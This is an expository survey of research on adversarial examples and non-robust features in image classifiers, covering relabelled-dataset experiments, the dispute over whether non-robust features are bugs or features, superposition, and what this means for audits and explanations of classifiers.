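Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple case in which a feature is both very useful and very brittle. Suppose we have 100 independent measurements, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 62% of the time.

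The average of all 100 also has a mean of 0.3 times the label, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so it classifies 99.9% of cases correctly.

Now let an adversary shift each measurement by 0.6 against the label. The mean changes from 0.3 times the label to −0.3 times the label, and the average is wrong as reliably as it was right before:

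| | Correct before the shift | Correct after the shift | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Average of 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

A shift of 0.6 is well within the normal variation of any one measurement, so each measurement would look normal on its own. With more measurements, the necessary shift is smaller. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If these were independent, each would need a mean of only 0.008 times the label for their average to predict the label with 99.9% accuracy, and shifts of 0.016 would reverse the result. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they show how changes too small to see could together change the answer.

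Tsipras and colleagues also add one robust feature, which matches the label 95% of the time and is too large for the adversary to reverse. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an adversary, but to do better it has to use the weak measurements. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on untouched cases has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training optimizes only accuracy on untouched cases, so it produces the brittle classifier.

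### Why such a feature has no ordinary name

"The average of the hundred measurements" is a good description only because every measurement counts equally and in the same direction. In a picture, each value would have its own weight, and some weights would be negative. Describing the feature exactly would then take a list of 3,072 weights, even for a tiny CIFAR-10 picture.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built such a feature from photographs of trucks and frogs. Goh measured how useful and how robust each of the main patterns of variation in these photographs was. None was clearly both useful and non-robust. The fine patterns were brittle, but they were also only weakly predictive of the label. Goh then discarded the more robust patterns and added up the rest, giving each a plus or minus sign according to the class it was weakly associated with. The sum was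 useful and non-robust.

The patterns in such a sum may have nothing in common except that each is slightly more typical of one class. People usually name things they can pick out and recognise again, such as a stripe or a wheel, and nobody would pick out this collection.

A feature can be brittle and still have a name. The traces of JPEG compression are faint and brittle, but they have a name because they have a single, known cause. So when Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", the "thus" is too strong. A non-robust feature might be just as easy to describe if its many parts had a common cause that someone could identify.

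### The robustified training set

The features in real photographs aren't labeled, so Ilyas and colleagues needed an indirect way to separate the robust ones from the rest. Their first method uses a network trained adversarially. Each step of this training finds the perturbation that most increases the network's error and then adjusts the network to resist it, which discourages the use of non-robust features.

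Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers in the network's last layer before its decision. For each training picture $x$, the researchers made a replacement:

1. Pick another training picture at random, regardless of its label.
2. Adjust its pixels little by little to make $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the picture being adjusted. On CIFAR-10 they made 1,000 adjustments per picture.
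3. Give the result the label of $x$.

The replacement now looks like $x$ to the robust network. Whatever that network ignores should still come mostly from the random starting picture, which has nothing to do with the label. As a control, they made a second set in the same way with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on both sets by the ordinary method and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

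| Training | Accuracy on untouched pictures | With perturbations up to 0.25 | With perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robustified set withstood many attacks even though its training included no perturbations. So brittleness depends at least partly on the training pictures, not just the training method. The control pictures mostly resembled their random starting pictures, so many looked mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on them classified ordinary photographs with 87.7% accuracy.

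However, the separation is less clean than it seems. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with stronger attacks that could change every value in a picture by up to 8 of 255 levels. Under these attacks, a network trained on their robustified set was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for one with adversarial training. They also used the first network to make another set of pictures by the same method, and these looked like their starting pictures, much as they do when the method uses an ordinary network. They conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which a robustified picture can still contain because robust features may themselves be made up of many non-robust ones.

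### Pictures that look mislabelled

The second method tests non-robust features more directly. It starts with an ordinary network $C$, trained on the original pictures, and a picture $x$ with the label $y$. The researchers choose a different label $t$ as a target and look for a nearby picture that $C$ assigns to it:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

$L_C(x', t)$ is the network's loss when $t$ is taken as the correct answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change, again 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The search uses projected gradient descent. It takes 100 small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The new picture then goes into a new training set with the label $t$.

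A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "frog", and its only connection with frogs is a perturbation that people can hardly see. A new network is trained from scratch on thousands of such pictures, then tested on the original test set, where pictures of dogs are unmodified and labeled "dog".

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they picked each picture's target at random, so a dog's target could be frog, ship or any other class. For the fixed-target set, they always used the next class on the list. With CIFAR-10's usual order, the target was deer for every cat, dog for every deer and frog for every dog.

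They used two datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table shows accuracy on the original test pictures, together with figures from the replication by Crawford and colleagues:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026 replication) | Restricted ImageNet (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
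| Random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. A network trained almost entirely on pictures that looked mislabelled was right more than six times as often. It also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately assembled test set, where the fixed-target network scored 44%, so the result isn't limited to one set of test pictures.

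The Restricted ImageNet figures are higher but harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so unless the test set is balanced, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. Training on either relabelled set would not bias a network towards that answer, but its overall accuracy could still depend heavily on how well it recognised dogs. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so its results are a better guide.

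The basic finding is easy to reproduce. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each rebuilt the experiment independently and got it to work, though both had been sceptical. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the random-target result in the 2026 replication is within about a point of the original but the fixed-target result is ten points lower.

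The result also depends heavily on the type of perturbation. Following an idea of Nakkiran's, Crawford and colleagues made perturbations that fooled one network but left the answers of several others, trained the same way from different random starting points, largely unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. So a perturbation can change one network's answer without containing anything another network can learn from, though the perturbations that standard attacks produce evidently do contain something learnable.

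### Could visible features leak into the new training set?

In the random-target set, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels. But the perturbation might add a faint trace of the target's visible features, such as a slight blue tint for "ship". A person would not notice the tint, but a network might learn from it to associate blue with ships, which would help it recognise real ships later. The network's accuracy would then come partly from a robust feature that a person could name.

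*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because no perturbation can make a cat's value negative.

If the targets are random, half the pictures with the new label "cat" are cats, whose value rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose value rises to −0.9, so the average is 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the average for the new label "dog" is −0.1. The difference is small, but it has the right sign, so a network that learned to answer "cat" for positive values would get every untouched picture right.

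In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested for leakage on the real pictures. Goh trained a simple linear model to be robust and took the ten features it used, one per class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its robustness can be calculated. Goh then trained a second linear model on the random-target set using only these ten features, and it scored 23.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

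So some leakage does occur, and there could be more than this, since a deeper network might pick up robust features that a linear model can't. But the 23.5% is not a slice of the 63.3%. It includes the 10% that guessing would give, and a network with access to everything in the pictures might not use these ten features at all. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet.)

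The objection fails for the fixed-target set because its visible features are misleading. In the example of cats and dogs, every cat has the label "dog". The perturbation can lower a cat's feature value only from 1 to 0.9, so "dog" goes with strongly positive values and "cat" with strongly negative ones. A network that learned this would get every untouched picture wrong. The perturbation still leaves a faint trace of the target, but the picture's real content outweighs it. After training on the fixed-target set, Goh's linear model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

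Whatever raised the fixed-target network to 43.7% must therefore have been strong enough to overcome visible features that pointed the other way. Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often this network followed the visible features, by shifting the labels of the test pictures in the same way as the training labels, so that "deer" became the correct answer for a cat. They repeated both tests with perturbations made by an adversarially trained network:

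| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the second row, the perturbations contained little that was useful, so the new network learned from what was visible and called cats "deer". In the first row, the new network had the same visible evidence during training but followed the perturbations much more often. About 40% of its answers fitted neither pattern, which is perhaps unsurprising after training on such contradictory pictures.

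This result also helps address a gap in the definitions. Goh showed that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless brittle one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. For example, a feature could add random-looking noise to a measure of how furry an animal is. An adversary could reverse the total by changing only the noise, even though only the fur carries information about the label. If real networks used only such mixtures, the fixed-target network would have learned to connect fur with the wrong animals and failed the original test, but it did much better than guessing.

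In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used random targets on five collections of small medical pictures. A network trained only on relabelled tissue slides reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, and one trained on relabelled chest X-rays for pneumonia reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Medical pictures therefore probably contain useful non-robust features too, but visible features may have leaked into the training sets, and Mouton and colleagues don't report a fixed-target version that would rule this out.

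### What the accuracy figures measure

The experiment is strong evidence that features people can't see in a picture can be enough to produce much of a network's accuracy. Researchers separately dispute where these features come from. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), for instance, explains the same result by the shape of a network's boundary between classes, without appealing to non-robust features.

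The 63.3% measures how accurate a network can be when non-robust features, the faint patterns in the pixels, are nearly all it has to learn from. It is not the share of an ordinary network's decisions that depends on those features. The adversarially trained network scored 90.8% while relying mainly on robust features, and if both figures were shares of the same total, they would add up to 154%. They overlap because much of the information in a photograph is redundant, so a network can recognise the same frog from either its outline or the faint patterns. An ordinary network has both to learn from, and finding out how much it uses each takes a different measurement. The 43.7% isn't a share either, because the visible features in that experiment were actively misleading.

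The attacks themselves are better evidence of reliance. Perturbations of length 0.5 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to zero, so changing features that people can't see certainly changes its output. But an attack searches a vast number of possible changes for the most damaging one. Its success is evidence that these features *can* override everything else in a picture, and only weak evidence of how much they contribute when the picture is unaltered.

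The experiment also doesn't show that non-robust features are spurious. They predict the label in test photographs the network has never seen, and some, such as the fine texture of fur, may well be part of what the label means. Others could be traces of how people collected or processed the photographs. A trace present in both the training and the test photographs would also raise accuracy, so we can't use accuracy to distinguish the two cases.

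Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say that perturbations can work by changing useful features, but they accept that some exploit flaws in a network. They also don't claim that every network will learn the non-robust features in its training pictures.

### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This matters directly for language-based audits, because an explanation that people fully understand will leave out part of what the model uses. They add that methods that make explanations tidier by favouring patterns that look sensible to people can hide features the model depends on.

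If this is right, an audit finding that the classifier relies on flowers might be correct about the flowers but omit much of what determines the classifier's output, and it would still look complete.

Heatmaps give some support to the argument. Mouton and colleagues compared heatmaps from an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on a CT scan of a kidney. The adversarially trained network's heatmap concentrated on the relevant anatomy and hardly changed when they perturbed the scan, while the ordinary network's looked almost like noise and changed markedly. This is a single example, but Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained networks respond to parts of a picture that make more sense to people.

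However, the argument requires that non-robust features can't be put into words, and the 2019 experiment didn't test that. It shows that the relabelled pictures look mislabelled to someone viewing them normally. People usually can't see differences in JPEG quality either, yet "the classifier relies on JPEG quality" can be meaningful and faithful. The conclusion holds for non-robust features that have no usable description, but nobody knows what proportion lack one.

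Ilyas and colleagues think the solution has to come from training that builds human assumptions about what matters into the model. Adversarial training is one way to do this, though it reduces accuracy. Mouton and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%. When they damaged the test pictures in ways such as noise, blur and compression, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate, compared with 24.9% for the network without adversarial training. But adversarial training discourages only those features that a small perturbation can reverse, so a network trained this way could still rely on the beach behind a seabird.

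## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the model

An adversarial perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a frog might add a faint pattern that real pictures of frogs tend to contain. It might instead exploit a flaw in that particular network's weights that corresponds to nothing in the photographs.

If the perturbation adds a pattern found in real frogs, a language-based audit that doesn't mention the pattern has missed a feature that predicts the label. If it exploits a quirk of the model, the audit has missed very little, because a quirk doesn't predict the label in the training data and so can't be a spurious feature or a shortcut. Researchers usually call the first case a "feature" and the second a "bug". The more perturbations turn out to exploit bugs, the fewer undescribed features they are evidence for.

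### Perturbations with nothing to learn

Ilyas and colleagues showed that a new network can learn to recognise real classes mostly from perturbations. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes perturbations from which a new network does not learn to recognise real classes.

Suppose the aim is to make a network $f$ call a dog a plane. An ordinary attack may add a faint trace of sky blue, which other networks trained on the same photographs will also associate with planes. To avoid such shared features, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same type from different random starting points, and looked for a small change to the picture $x$ that minimises

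$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y_{targ}$ is "plane", $y$ is "dog", and $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over the ten extra networks $f_i$. The first term pushes $f$ towards "plane" while the second keeps the other networks at "dog", so the perturbation has to work through something that only $f$ responds to.

Nakkiran tried the results on a newly trained network outside the ten. The last two columns below come from repeating the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, in which every perturbed picture gets the label of the next class:

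| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on them, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8 of 255 levels per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

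A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures mostly classified cats as "deer", the label cats had in the training data. It had learned from the visible content and apparently not from the perturbations.

The second term rewards changes that make the ten other networks more likely to classify the picture as a dog, so the perturbations may contain features of the original class. Those features would support the wrong labels in this experiment and lower the scores in the fourth column. Crawford and colleagues also ran a version with random targets, where such features would have nothing to do with the labels, and still got a result close to guessing.

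Quirks are evidently easy to find, since a small change to nearly any picture was enough to exploit one. An adversarial example on its own is therefore not evidence of an undescribed feature. In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the result fits their earlier finding that a new network learns more from a set of perturbations that transfers better to other networks.

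A network can become brittle even when the data contain no non-robust features. In a toy problem of Nakkiran's, every picture is all black or all white with slight noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness is enough to tell the two classes apart, and no small change can turn black into white. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, could flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the training pictures, so the brittleness seems to come from memorising the wrong labels.

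Nakkiran's objection to the usual definition of a non-robust feature goes further than Goh's. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the images in the data and differs only on images that never occur naturally, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition.

### Sorting perturbations with other networks

Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's use of other networks into a measurement. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. If a perturbation changes the predictions of these other networks too, it probably alters a feature that all of them learned from the data. The score is

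$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the averaged prediction, $x_{src}$ and $x_{adv}$ are the picture before and after the attack, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between two ordinary pictures from the original and target classes. A score of 1 means that the other networks treat the perturbed dog about as differently from the original as they would treat a real frog. A score near 0 means that they hardly react.

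The next table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Its three middle columns count only successful attacks. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures and the network's 94.1% accuracy on unmodified images.

| Largest change per value | Still correct under attack | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Test pictures newly fooled with a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
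| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 14% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 29% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The weakest attacks that succeed are mostly quirks, or close to it, while the strongest almost always alter features that the other networks share. The network may still have quirks at 8/255, since Nakkiran's method found one for nearly every picture at that strength, though on a smaller network. An ordinary attack follows whatever direction lowers the loss, and with more room it tends to end up at features of the data. The percentages therefore show what the attack tends to find, not the proportions of quirks and features inside a network.

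To check the score, Crawford and colleagues slightly altered the perturbed pictures by flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring them, as they had done with the training pictures. Ordinary perturbations of up to 16/255 still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the pictures. Because slight alterations usually undo the effect of these perturbations, the quirks they exploit are unlikely to affect many natural photographs.

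They repeated the measurement on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on networks trained in other ways. Each figure is the share of successful attacks that score below 0.05:

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | 9.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
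| CIFAR-10, robustified set | – | 27.8% | 22.6% | 6.4% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | – | – | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| SVHN, ordinary | – | 22.3% | 13.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | – |
| SVHN, sharpness-aware | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| SVHN, robustified set | – | 16.4% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% | – |
| SVHN, adversarial training | – | – | 5.2% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network seems to have many quirks, but few attacks on it succeed. At a perturbation size of 5/255, only about 3% of all test pictures both newly fool the network and have a score below 0.05.

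Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, removed most of the quirks but didn't make the shared features any harder to manipulate. The average perturbation needed to manipulate them had a length of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training can therefore remove most quirks with little compute, but it leaves nearly all the non-robust features still to be explained.

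The score assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn the same features, which Crawford and colleagues acknowledge won't always hold. If one network learns a real pattern that the others don't learn, the score will count it as a quirk. Conversely, because all five networks have the same design and training procedure, a weakness that comes from the design would look like a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues also expect quirks and features to form a continuous range, which makes any cutoff somewhat arbitrary.

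These measurements all start from an attack, but an audit is usually about ordinary pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test pictures on which robust models do better than standard ones, and reports causal evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard models there. Any two models will disagree about some pictures, so finding such a set proves little by itself. If the causal evidence holds up, some errors that an audit tries to explain come from non-robust features even when no attacker is involved.

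### Usefulness under other training methods

If non-robust features are in the data, one might expect other kinds of training to pick them up too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using supervised training, which relies on labels, and three methods that don't. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise.

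They made robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure of adjusting one picture until a network represents it like another. They trained an encoder on each version by each method, added a simple linear classifier, and tested it on ordinary pictures. They then divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved after training on the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios:

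| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lowest of four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, lowest of four methods | 0.672 | 0.134 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training only | 0.880 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give a ratio of a little over 0.1 for a method that normally does well. Non-robust features therefore lost most, but not quite all, of their usefulness under at least one method.

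A pattern can predict labels in real photographs whether or not a given training method learns it. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and "not real features". Each non-robust picture still looks like the picture it was made from, and nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over that visible content. Contrastive training even teaches an encoder to ignore small changes in colour.

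Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They extracted non-robust features from encoders trained without labels and started from random noise instead of photographs, so that no visible content competed with the features. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Source of the features | New supervised network | New contrastive | New masked | New diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
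| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The supervised network could use anything in the noise that predicted its labels, yet it reached only 18.7%, while contrastive training reached 60.0%. It may have learned features of the noise that don't carry over to photographs. Either way, which non-robust features a network learns evidently depends a good deal on the training method.

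The separation between methods isn't complete. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version that just pushed the encoder's output away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%. (An attack aimed directly at classification left 0.8%.)

Despite these results, someone auditing a supervised classifier still has to consider non-robust features, because the classifier relies on them even if they are useless to other models. They may even be harder to find, because auditing tools such as CLIP were trained differently. Li and colleagues didn't test CLIP, but if non-robust features transfer to it just as badly, an audit that uses CLIP to compare pictures may be unable to detect these features, let alone describe them.

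### Interference inside the network

Another explanation is based on how networks store what they have learned. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet distinguishes 1,000 classes using the 512 numbers in its last layer before the decision. It can give each class or concept its own direction in the space of those numbers, but only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. Using more than 512 is called superposition, and it makes the directions overlap.

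Suppose concept $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, of length 1, and is present to degree $a_i$. When the network reads off concept $j$ from its internal numbers $\mathbf{h}$, it gets

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference, which stays small in ordinary pictures because most concepts are absent. But if 100 other concepts each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by a barely noticeable 0.05 raises the reading for "frog" by 0.5.

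Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each input is rarely active, inputs seldom interfere with each other, so the network packs in more of them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the inputs were active. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged inputs in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

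In a real ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could show only that robustness affects superposition, and their evidence was indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less overlap. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active autoencoder entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack nudges many concepts at once. Nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from interference.

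Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attacks interference should produce. In small linear networks, the best perturbation for changing class $j$ into class $k$ alters each input in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with the difference between the directions of $k$ and $j$. A standard attack found perturbations almost parallel to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

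Correlations between inputs also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When some inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% did. When correlations linked all the inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

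This complicates Crawford and colleagues' score. If the other networks share the same arrangement, an attack that exploits interference would affect them too, and so would count as using a feature of the data. The arrangement does come from the data in a sense, because correlations there determine it. But the attack might work by nudging features for ship hulls and horse legs, which have nothing to do with frogs.

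In larger networks the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow last layer, and used the overlaps between classes to predict side effects. For example, an attack that changes a truck into a car should also make "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely. They then correlated the predicted side effects with the actual ones:

| Width of the layer as a share of the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
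|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, correlation | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The prediction works best for a CIFAR-10 network with a layer so narrow that the network misclassifies four in ten images, and poorly for the most accurate network. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, had a similar effect to narrowing the layer, even when the layer was wide. The measurement covers only overlaps between classes in the last layer, so interference in earlier layers could matter more than these figures suggest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

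The more interference is responsible, the fewer features lack a description. The perturbation would still look like noise, but each of its parts could belong to a concept with an ordinary name, and the combination would have no meaning of its own.

Interference alone doesn't easily explain why a network trained on perturbed pictures recognises real frogs. If a perturbation consisted only of faint ship hulls and horse legs, learning to call them "frog" shouldn't help the network recognise real ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere, but they don't test this. In Stevinson and colleagues' formula, the best attack also raises the evidence for the target class itself, and a new network could learn from that part of the perturbation. That part would then be a feature of the data.

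*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. In the same kind of toy network, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 inputs strong and 70 weak, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. On this account, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

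The match is perfect, but the set-up makes a perfect match rather easy to get. The strong inputs are 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the loss depends on squared errors, so losing a weak input raises the loss about 1/900 as much as losing a strong one. The network also reconstructs its inputs and has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here only means weak. Elimadi presents the data as an approximation and leaves tests on real networks to later work.

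### Small parts of things with names

Some non-robust features may be recognisable parts of objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose as examples. Such details are brittle because a small change can erase or imitate them, but they occur together with the large shapes that people use to recognise the animal. Springer and colleagues call this entanglement, and distinguish it from brittle dataset artefacts that are unrelated to the object.

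To test for entanglement, they trained networks on relabelled, perturbed pictures, so that mainly non-robust features could help. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. A network that relied purely on unconnected artefacts should do no better than guessing. The columns show how large a perturbation the adversarially trained network had learned to resist:

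| Training set | Ordinary test pictures | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1/2 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

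The fixed-target rows are the stricter test, because visible features that leaked into training would lower those scores. On CIFAR-10, the scores are only 1 to 4 points above guessing. On ImageNet-9, they are about twice the 11% that guessing would give, assuming the nine classes are equally common in the test set.

The rebuilt pictures may also retain some non-robust features, given what Crawford and colleagues found about robustified pictures, and a network might be recognising those directly. Entanglement is probably real to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show how common it is, and it didn't identify any particular feature as a whisker or a nose.

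If many non-robust features turn out to be like a cat's whiskers, the problem for audits would be smaller for two reasons. Whiskers are easy to describe, and they aren't spurious, since they are part of what makes an animal a cat. The artefacts, which auditors most need to find, would remain.

Entanglement may also explain why networks differ. One network may learn to recognise dogs by the nose and another by the fur, although both patterns are in the data. In line with this, an ordinary ResNet-50 was only 58.3% accurate on pictures rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% accurate on those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's. A perturbation that alters only the nose might then fail to transfer to the network that relies on fur, and a feature with a simple name would count as a quirk under Crawford and colleagues' score.

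### Perturbations that sway people slightly

People don't entirely ignore non-robust features. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at two perturbed versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the photograph's subject was unrelated to the question. For example, a participant might see two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to choose the more cat-like one.

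When the images were changed by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. Averaged over four sizes of perturbation, up to 16 levels, people's bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. People chose differently from the same pairs depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

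Quirks of individual networks probably played little part in this, because Veerabadran and colleagues made each perturbation to fool six networks at once and to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. These requirements make the perturbations more likely to have contained patterns from real photographs, but also less typical of adversarial perturbations in general.

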